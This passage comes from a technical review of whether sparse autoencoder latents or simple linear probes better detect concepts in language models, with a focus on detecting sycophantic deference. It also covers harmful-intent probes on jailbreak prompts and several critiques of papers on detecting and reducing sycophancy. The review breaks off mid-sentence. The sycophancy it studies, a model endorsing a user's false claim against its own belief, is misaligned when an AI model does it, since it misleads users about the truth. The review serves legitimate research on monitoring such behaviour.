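Other designs penalize similarity between decoder directions. Absorption increases this penalty because the absorbing latent along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the agreement latent, while the clean latents along $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of zero. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds such a penalty so that interventions on one latent disturb others less, and an earlier design, OrtSAE, is similar. Jin and colleagues object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because the gap is in the encoder's firing pattern.

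Their own method, C²R, uses latents' activity across a whole batch. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and the penalty grows with that similarity and with how much the activity is spread across both latents. The clean pair in the agreement example would receive no penalty. Jin and colleagues report that the method reduces splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Their proof that it discourages absorption requires a condition on the relative strength of the general feature, and that condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

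Penalties on overlap between latents could cause trouble for sycophancy, where some related features may have similar directions in the model. Pandey, for instance, found that leading attention heads write in related directions for mistaken users and for false statements. If the model represents these as two overlapping features, the penalty will push the latents away from the directions the model uses.

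Several designs build the hierarchy into the SAE instead. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with top-level latents and more specific ones beneath them, and it penalises the reconstruction error of the top level alone. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes one that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which allows the directions of related latents to overlap.

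### Absorption in sycophancy latents

The published absorption rates come from a spelling task, identifying a word's first letter. The original absorption study, the main Matryoshka experiments, *SAEBench* and *Tree SAE* (2026) all use this task, and none measures absorption in latents for sycophancy, agreement or truth. A rate of 0.49 for first letters can't be applied to agreement, which depends on a whole reply rather than a single word.

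Whether to expect absorption depends on how the model represents sycophancy, not on the fact that every sycophantic agreement is by definition an agreement (as every "short" starts with S). If the model has a separate feature that occurs only when it endorses a false claim, the conditions for absorption are in place. If it has only a general agreement feature and a general correctness feature, each often occurs without the other, and absorption should be weak or absent.

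The measurement looks feasible for agreement. Researchers could train a probe on a filled grid, find the main agreement latents, and list the agreeing replies where those latents are inactive. They could then check whether another latent supplies the agreement direction in those replies. The probe should be reliable enough, since directions from Vennemeyer and colleagues picked out nearly all the disagreements in Llama-3.3-70B. The measurement would be harder for sycophancy, because the method treats the probe as ground truth and researchers still disagree about what a sycophancy probe detects.

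Until someone does this, a latent's failure to fire is weak evidence that the concept is absent. If a flattery latent doesn't fire on a medical answer, the answer may contain no flattery, or a latent for reassuring patients may have absorbed it.

### Putting the pieces back together

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that nobody has to rely on one latent. Absorption moves information to other latents without destroying it, and an SAE probe can collect it again. In the agreement example, let $z_1$ be the strength of the agreement latent and $z_2$ that of the absorbing one. The score

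$$z_1 + \frac{z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

equals 1 for genuine and sycophantic agreement alike, so two latents recover the agreement feature exactly. The second latent alone identifies the sycophantic replies.

Combining latents to detect a feature works well if only a few have absorbed it. In the first-letter experiments, adding a second latent for the letter L raised F1 by about 0.08, but each one after that added less than 0.01. Absorbing latents often respond to single words, so recovering every missed word could require many of them.

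A long list of latents is hard to interpret. Suppose an SAE probe for agreement uses 30 latents, including ones described as "vaccines" and "contract law". The "contract law" latent may have weight because it has absorbed agreement about contracts, or because users who asked about contracts in the training data were right more often, so the model agreed with them more. The description doesn't distinguish these explanations, and the second is the kind of confound that readable latents were supposed to expose.

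The probe also needs labelled examples of each absorbed case. If no training reply agrees with a claim about contracts, the training data provide no evidence for giving that latent any weight, and the probe will miss such agreement later. A linear probe on the raw activations is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on how the dictionary divides the feature. In the agreement example, the direction $a$ gives a score of 1 on every agreeing reply, including those where the agreement latent doesn't fire.

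## Whether dictionaries detect concepts better than simple probes

Despite splitting and absorption, an SAE probe could beat a probe on raw activations if its inductive bias towards a few meaningful latents helps enough. That advantage should be greatest when examples are scarce, labels are wrong or the data change. Researchers have tested this prediction on more than a hundred tasks. Hardly any involve sycophancy, but anyone building a sycophancy detector is likely to face the same conditions.

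### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text, along with the model's Gemma Scope dictionaries.

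Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The study measured how much SAE probes help someone who already has several methods and uses whichever looks best on each task. For each task, the researchers picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUROC is the benefit of adding SAE probes.

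Separate test data matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Suppose ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent error of about 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.83 on average, so that probe will seem to beat a baseline whose true AUROC is 0.82.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. That is no surprise, since plentiful clean data leave little for an inductive bias to do. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

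| Difficulty | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

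On average, SAE probes brought no improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, and these results also held in Llama-3.1-8B. Under distribution shift, logistic regression usually did better. Probing performance rose slightly with newer SAE designs across eight released between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The toolkit test puts SAEs at a slight disadvantage. Several SAE probes enter the selection together, which makes it more likely that an overfitted one is chosen. With only a few examples, many methods also tie at a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, even if it performed poorly. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, it still did worse on average under every condition.

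For rare behaviours, training a probe with many more negative examples may be a simpler remedy than using a dictionary. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples with either equally few negatives or hundreds or thousands of them. The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and by 0.055 on a test of honesty under pressure. A researcher with three confirmed cases of deference can likewise add many honest replies, which are usually easy to collect.

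### What the latents got right and wrong

In the "living room" task, one latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English text (AUROC 0.999) but poorly in French translations (0.64). Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French.

The researchers tried to repair the latent-based probes by having a language model rank the top eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropping the least relevant ones. This helped on two of three tasks, but recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the shift. On the living-room task, the latent ranked last was described as responding to laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts (0.65). The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which latents would transfer.

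SAEs looked more useful for finding errors in data. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but weren't, such as "He will can go". Three language models were used to relabel 1,000 sentences, and their majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was the most accurate, the SAE probe came second and logistic regression was much less accurate.

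That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the right answer on a mislabelled sentence is always the opposite of the label, so any detector that often disagrees with the labels will do well there. Across all sentences, scored against the corrected labels, the detectors were about equally accurate, so the latent made more mistakes than the others on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression could also find labelling errors. Of the sentences labelled grammatical, those it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were mostly ungrammatical.

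In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human from AI writing, and a latent for punctuation did surprisingly well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found the same flaw by running the ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The latents made the confound quicker to find, which could be useful for sycophancy data, where the sycophantic replies may share an apology or a stock phrase.

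### Why the first positive results reversed

The same researchers had published a more favourable account of SAEs in 2024. According to Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, it showed that SAEs worked better in certain cases, such as very small datasets or corrupted labels. By 2025 the researchers had changed their minds, because promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they put more effort into the baselines.

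Bricken and others at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting prompts about biological weapons. They took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in the prompt, so a latent that fired on a single word still counted. They also took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, which makes little sense because the maxima can come from different tokens. If one token has the activation $(3, 0)$ and another $(0, 3)$, the result is $(3, 3)$, a vector that the model never produced.

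Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline, an attention-pooled probe, with the score

$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(h_t \cdot q)\,(h_t \cdot v).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training finds both $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $v$, which is the direction to read there. The new baseline removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins:

| SAE probe | Probe on raw activations | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
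|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

These percentages are based on small counts. The paper reports a sample of 60 tasks, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The exact win rate is uncertain, though the direction of the change is clear enough.

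Gallifant and others also reported that SAE classifiers beat classifiers on raw activations. They pooled latents over tokens, reduced each latent to on or off, and used the whole dictionary, while their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the conflicting results to pooling alone, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. Reducing latents to on or off is an unlikely explanation, since it worsened performance when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

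The two approaches can perform equally well on easier tasks. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports an average score of 92.21 for both SAE latents and raw activations across eight text-classification datasets. Those tests used familiar kinds of text, so they don't show which detector would work better on unfamiliar kinds.

### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B under distribution shift. Some of the prompts contained a jailbreak. They expected a few latents for concepts such as danger and violence to transfer better than a dense probe, which can use every coordinate of the activations.

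The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests inside four kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests containing alarming text, such as a request to count the words. The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The dense probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted them and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse than the dense probe after the shift.

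The dictionaries may have done worse than the probes because of their training data. DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model on general text rather than on the model's conversations. The team therefore used conversations both to train new dictionaries and to continue training the old ones. The two methods helped about equally, but they closed only about half the gap with the probes.

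Part of the problem was that the dictionaries had discarded information. On familiar prompts, a dense probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction, which draws on all the latents, had an AUROC only 0.0018 lower than a probe trained on raw activations. On shifted prompts, the gap was 0.048, and it was still 0.039 with a chat-tuned dictionary. Better selection of latents can't recover what the reconstruction leaves out, and the loss would hardly have shown up on an ordinary validation set.

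The dense probe was almost perfect, so the SAE probes had little room to beat it. A harder task might have given them a better chance. The dense probe also benefited from the dictionaries. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one for question marks separated the classes very well, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, and acknowledge that the dense probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and transferred worse.

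The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Besides the experiment above, it cited the 113-task study and negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering, where SAEs were uncompetitive on the AxBench benchmark. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat good baselines. It thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour.

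### Neither tool transfers reliably

Dense probes don't always generalize well to data unlike their training data. Heindrich and colleagues studied "answerability", whether a question can be answered from the information available. They trained detectors on about 2,000 questions about encyclopedia passages, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and dictionaries of 131,000 latents. On new questions of the same kind, a linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best single latents were about 80% accurate.

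In layer 31, results on other data varied widely. The probe and the autoencoder latents both did well on equations that might contain an undefined variable. A few latents matched the probe on short passages with similar questions, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Another test asked for the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person, so the model had to recognise whether it knew about the person. A few latents did well on this test, but the probe did badly.

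The celebrity result is encouraging for dictionaries, but it compares one probe with several latents, and nobody could have known in advance which latent would do well. At layer 20, there were good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but they weren't the ones selected using the encyclopedia questions. Combining more latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but didn't beat the best single latent on the others. A dictionary may therefore contain a latent that transfers, but a researcher may select a different one based on the available labels.

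Vicentino's 2026 study of a larger model also concerns whether a model recognises something. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested detectors of known and unknown entities in Qwen3.6-27B:

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Logistic regression, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
| Difference in means | 0.859 | not given |

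Vicentino calls the latent statistically indistinguishable from the probes and values it mainly for interpretability. But overlapping intervals don't show that two detectors are equally good. If we treat the errors as independent, the intervals are compatible with anything from a small advantage for the latent to an advantage of about 0.17 for logistic regression. Comparing the two detectors' scores on each question would probably narrow that range. The study is consistent with the other results, in which a single latent is usually somewhat worse than a probe, but it is too small to add much evidence.

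### Can a random dictionary do as well?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested in two ways whether a latent that detects a concept fairly well shows that the SAE has found one of the model's features.

The first test used synthetic data, so the true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

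If a model has a feature for sycophantically deferring to a false claim, that feature may rarely be active in the general text on which researchers train SAEs. A dictionary could therefore miss the feature and still reconstruct activations well.

The invented problem may be harder than the real one, though. When $s$ random features are active in $d$ dimensions, their overlap adds noise of roughly $\sqrt{s/d}$ to the reading of any one feature. This noise is 0.45 in the test, but would be about 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, with 80 active features. The autoencoder's design also matters a great deal: when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

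The second test used real activations and restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random. In the main classification comparison, a restricted SAE scored 0.69 and a fully trained one scored 0.72.

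The SAEs with restricted decoders could still learn, so their results don't show that trained SAEs are hardly better than random ones. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, which is nearly 30 times the typical overlap between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder, which also determines when a latent fires, could learn freely in both restricted versions.

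The version with a random encoder is therefore the most informative for detection. In one set of BatchTopK dictionaries, the best single latent was about 70% accurate after full training and 65% accurate with random encoder directions, where guessing would give 50%. Random directions achieved about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. With more than 70,000 of them, a few will correlate with almost any concept, and a researcher can use labelled examples to find those few.

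Training still accounts for the last five points. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The check is easy to apply to sycophancy. Anyone who reports a sycophancy latent should use the same labels to pick the best of an equal number of random directions, then compare the latent with that direction on new data.

### A few huge activation values

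*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) traces some of the odd behaviour of SAEs to "massive activations", enormous values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take on certain tokens, often the first. In some models, these values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction.

An SAE can rebuild the same direction from many different combinations of latents, and each training run produces a different one. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

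The dominant direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If it contains a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w}.$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is about 0.97, so an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance fails to explain about 13% of the variance outside $w$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside $w$.

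Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then matched across runs, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. The error outside the dominant direction fell by up to a third.

The repair barely affected detection. On four classification tasks, it changed the average accuracy of probes with 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model. The harmful-intent results, the answerability results and most of the 113-task study also came from the Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected to begin with. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction's share falls from 97% to 3% without the first token, and Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token. Massive activations are a good reason to distrust rankings of "important" latents in some models, but even if they damaged the dictionaries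 used in earlier comparisons, they don't explain why SAE probes did worse there.

### SAE probes in a deployed system

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that the interpretability company Goodfire built in 2025 for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The detector finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on artificial messages, although it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

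Goodfire ran messages through Llama-3.1-8B and compared two kinds of classifiers for detecting personal information, one using raw activations and the other using 32,768 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. The gap was modest on artificial messages like those in the training set. On real messages, the SAE probes missed far less personal information than the probes on raw activations, and they also beat attention-based probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

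A sycophancy detector would face this kind of shift, because researchers often train on replies they have constructed and want to detect deference in real conversations. But the account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the technique, and the comparison may favour latents. The main SAE probe was a random forest, and the main probe on raw activations used boosted decision trees. Decision trees usually test one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates. This objection applies less to the attention-based probes, which did perform closer to the SAE probes.

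SAE probes had no advantage over probes on raw activations when the data were only in English. A small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding exact matches and beat them at finding partial ones. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones, including the larger shift, the Japanese text, a smaller dictionary and the need to classify each token instead of a whole prompt. The last reason would not apply to deference, which is usually a property of a whole reply.

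### What defenders reply

Some defenders object that the 113-task study used one layer for every task. A concept might have its own latent in layer 12 but be spread over many weak signals by layer 20. A dense probe can add up all the weak signals, while a sparse one can't. Suppose there are 50 independent signals, each of which separates the two classes by 0.3 standard deviations. With $k$ of them, the AUROC is

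$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One signal gives 0.58, 16 give 0.80 and all 50 give 0.93.

It is fair to object that layer 20 may put sparse probes at a disadvantage, especially since Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because the baselines did best there. The answerability results also changed a lot between layers 20 and 31. A fairer test would use validation data to pick the best layer for each method. But if a sparse probe works only at the right layer, finding that layer takes labelled data and, usually, a separate dictionary for each layer. A dense probe depends less on the choice of layer.

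Another reply is that a dictionary's latents may match the model's concepts rather than ours. One commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent in nearly every case. A latent that tracked this concept perfectly would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but it might be more useful for understanding how the model works. Similarly, a model's concept of excessive praise could differ from that of two schoolteachers.

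This reply drops the claim that dictionaries are better at detecting concepts that people have defined. A company that wants to enforce its own definition of flattery should train a probe on that definition. The commenter instead proposed testing whether latents predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. For sycophancy, the test could be whether they predict that the model is about to abandon its answer. But a researcher can also train a dense probe to predict this, so the latents would still have to outperform the probe, or at least transfer better.

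Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might have only a small advantage in such tests. If so, their results are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's features, but someone who needs a detector has little reason to wait for better SAEs.

Many defenders say that detection was never the main purpose of SAEs, which should be judged on discovering concepts and tracing computations. Peng and colleagues proposed this division of labour, which means accepting that simple probes are better at detection. Smith and colleagues accept that dictionaries can help with exploration. But they point out that a dictionary of the model's true concepts should also help with practical tasks, so the failure of current dictionaries to do so is some evidence that these dictionaries fall short.

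Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, defended a different use in the discussion of that report. He thinks most of the value of interpretability comes from cases where people have no data that isolate the thing they care about. One of his examples is distinguishing a model that says what it believes is correct from one that says what the human believes is correct. Marks and others started with a profession classifier whose training data confounded profession with gender, and they used latents to remove its reliance on gender without any examples that separated the two.

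Marks concedes that a much simpler method, deleting certain words from the text, also works well on that task, so he is less confident that the approach will succeed on harder ones. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, because people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. They can do this for subtraction and geography by filling all four cells of the agreement grid, but not for legal or medical questions that nobody can answer. On those questions, a supervised probe will help only if what it learned from checkable questions carries over.

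## Direct comparisons on sycophancy data

Simple probes usually beat SAE latents on general benchmarks such as *AxBench*, but sycophancy could be an exception. Three studies from 2026 use SAEs to detect it. Where researchers trained both an SAE probe and a probe on raw activations, the two did about equally well on data similar to the training data. None of the three studies tested whether either method can tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

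### Two probes trained on the same replies

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) wanted to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B less sycophantic by retraining only a small part of each model. To choose that part, they trained one probe on SAE latents and another on raw activations.

The questions came from the public collections ELI5, AskHistorians and AmbigQA. Each question also had a second version containing a false belief, and Google's Gemini answered both. A language model then checked that one answer was sycophantic and the other wasn't. In the published example, the plain question is which movement the Die Brücke artists belonged to, and Gemini answers Expressionism. In the second version, the user says that an expert panel has unanimously chosen Impressionism and that the user is expected to agree. Gemini then calls the artists Impressionists. The probes were trained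 on about 1,200 of the 20,000 prompts.

These data cover only one cell of the agreement grid, replies that endorse a user's false claim. The other replies answer a question in which the user claims nothing, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the user is pushing an answer. The prompt alone may be enough for this, because O'Brien and colleagues took each latent's maximum and mean over the input sequence, which apparently includes the prompt.

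The forum post *Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope* describes a latent in Llama-3.1-8B that had an activation of 1.02 after a prompt reporting that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, and 0.096 at the same position in neutral prompts. It also fired on logic and mathematical notation, so a latent like this could sort the Die Brücke prompts correctly without responding to deference.

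### Two sets of accuracy figures

*A Few Bad Neurons* gives two conflicting accounts of which probe was more accurate:

| Where the figures appear | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Method section and an appendix | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Next paragraph of the method section, and the limitations | about 60% | about 80% |

The paper cites an appendix for the 60% and 80% figures, but that appendix gives 100% and 93% to 100%. Another appendix also describes the SAE probe as the less accurate of the two. The method section describes both sets of figures as results on familiar data, so a difference between familiar and unfamiliar data can't explain the conflict. The lower figures follow a description of a probe trained for a single pass through the data, so they may come from a shorter or earlier training run. The paper doesn't confirm this or otherwise explain the conflict.

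The higher figures are more credible. They are reported with a sample size of 400, which matches the 95% interval of 90.5% to 95.5% that O'Brien and colleagues give for the 93% result. It would also be strange for a probe on raw activations to reach only 60% when one class contains such obvious pressure. If the higher figures are right, using latents lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points, even though the researchers seem to have chosen the layers to suit the SAE probe. They treat the raw-activation probe as a ceiling on accuracy and prefer the SAE probe for other reasons.

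### What a few large weights show

The SAE probe had large weights on a few latents, while the raw-activation probe's weights clustered near zero with no outliers. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that most raw coordinates carry little signal.

That doesn't follow, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. A unit-length direction spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B has a weight of only 1/48 on each coordinate, yet it could separate the two classes perfectly. Rotating the axes could turn it into one large weight and 2,303 zeros. A few large weights on latents would be more useful if people could tell what those latents represent, but the paper doesn't describe any of them.

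Instead, the researchers passed the SAE probe's weights through the SAE's decoder, which gave one number for each coordinate of the input to the model's MLP blocks. They selected the coordinates with the largest numbers, which were 3.2% of coordinates in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. These made up 20% of the total. If the numbers followed a bell curve, the largest 3% would make up about 10%, so the concentration is modest.

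The paper calls the selected coordinates "neurons", but by its own description, selecting one makes trainable the weights that read from or write to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The method therefore starts with latents to avoid arbitrary coordinates, then uses those same coordinates to choose which weights to retrain.

Large probe weights are also weak evidence of which features a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

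Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing latents selected by both direction and how strongly they fired flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for latents selected by direction alone.

These experiments used factual statements under an instruction to deceive, so they bear on sycophancy only indirectly. But O'Brien and colleagues also selected by weight alone, and they didn't retrain an equal number of random coordinates for comparison. Their results therefore don't show that either probe found the right part of the model.

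### Retraining guided by each probe

For the retraining itself, O'Brien and colleagues paired prompts containing false beliefs with non-sycophantic replies. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer:

| Questions | Model | Before | SAE probe | Raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 2B | 91.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| | 9B | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
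| Philosophy | 2B | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| | 9B | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 |
| Politics | 2B | 50.2 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| | 9B | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 |

The paper's text lists politics among the areas where sycophancy fell, but its tables show a rise in both models with both probes. In the 2B model, the rate rose from 50% to 80% with the SAE probe and to 86% with the raw-activation probe.

The drops to 50% on the other questions are also hard to interpret, because each question offers one sycophantic and one neutral answer, and a model that had started guessing would also score about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues warn that retraining so few neurons can make a model forget other abilities, but they report no test of general ability. The political results show that the 2B model wasn't guessing on every question, but they are little evidence that it had become less deferential.

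Neither probe was consistently the better guide. Across the paper's eight measures of sycophancy, the SAE-guided model was less sycophantic than the other model on seven in the 2B version and on three in the 9B version. Some of these differences are small. On one set of open-ended questions, the scores of 37.0% and 44.4% differ by two questions out of 27. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

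### The Hypocrisy Gap

A sycophantic model may recognise the right answer when asked neutrally, then explain why the user's wrong answer is correct. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to measure this mismatch with SAE latents:

1. They asked the model neutrally whether the correct answer to a question was correct, and did the same for a wrong answer. They recorded the latents at the last token of each prompt.
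2. They trained a logistic regression on these latents to separate true claims from false ones. Its weights gave a truth direction.
3. They told the model that the user believed the wrong answer. The model had to explain its reasoning in a few sentences and end with a fixed line saying whether the user was correct.
4. They averaged the latents over the model's reply and measured how far the average lay along the truth direction. This is the explanation score, $F$. The same measurement on the neutral prompt with the true claim gives the belief score, $T$.

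After putting both scores on the same scale, they define the gap as

$$H = T - F.$$

A large $H$ means that the latents aligned with the truth direction under the neutral question but less so during the explanation. The truth direction was trained with labels, so this is a supervised probe on SAE latents.

As a baseline, they took the difference in log-probability between the two possible final lines before the model wrote anything. The table gives the AUROC for detecting replies that sided with the user. It reverses the sign of $F$, because $H$ subtracts it:

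| Model | $H$ | $T$ alone | $-F$ alone | Log-probability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.763 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.639 | 0.499 |

The gap beats the baseline in all three models, which the paper presents as its main result. But on Gemma and Llama, the explanation score alone does better than the gap. The paper calls $F$ a poor and sometimes misleading indicator because its AUROC on Gemma is 0.237. With its sign reversed, as in $H$, $F$ has an AUROC of 0.763.

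The intervals for $H$ and $-F$ overlap, so $-F$ may not really be better. Still, the gap should have been clearly better if comparing belief with explanation were what mattered. Suppose instead that $T$ and $-F$ are two unrelated scores with bell-shaped distributions of equal width. Adding them would give an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_T) + \Phi^{-1}(A_{-F})}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $A_T$ and $A_{-F}$ are their separate AUROCs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This predicts 0.739 for Gemma, 0.547 for Qwen and 0.595 for Llama, all within 0.01 of the reported values. The gap therefore performs like the sum of a weak score and a somewhat better one, with no sign of extra information in the mismatch between them.

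The explanation score also has an unfair advantage over the baseline. It averages over the model's whole reply, while the baseline has to predict the verdict before the model writes its explanation. The reply's final line states the verdict, and Shiromani and colleagues don't say that they excluded it. Even without that line, an explanation usually makes clear who is right. A fairer baseline would use the same reply, and a text search for the final line would score 1.0.

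The paper also reports results for "hypocritical" sycophancy, limited to questions on which the model supposedly knows the truth. A question qualifies if the truth probe classifies the true claim as true, even if it also classifies the false claim as true. A probe that classified every claim as true would therefore qualify every question. On Qwen, the interval for $H$ is the same with and without this restriction, so it probably excluded hardly any questions.

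Shiromani and colleagues didn't train a truth direction on raw activations, which they could have done with the same prompts and regression, without the encoder. Their results may show that a truth direction carries some information about deference, but they don't show that SAE latents are better than raw activations for finding it.

### Tuning the dictionary on the task

Shiromani and colleagues suspected that general-purpose dictionaries lacked the right latents, so they trained new SAEs on activations from the sycophancy task. The new SAEs scored about 0.53 on the same benchmark, below the log-probability baseline in two of three models. They scored 0.56 to 0.59 on a task about identifying who wrote a poem.

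Tuning existing SAEs on the task appeared to work far better. The gap scored 0.964 in Gemma-7B and 0.943 in Mistral-7B, compared with baselines of 0.693 and 0.730. The paper doesn't give scores for these two models before tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't state whether the tuning data excluded the test questions.

The tuning objective raises another doubt. If $z_{\text{truth}}$ and $z_{\text{expl}}$ are the latents for the neutral prompt and the explanation, the loss is

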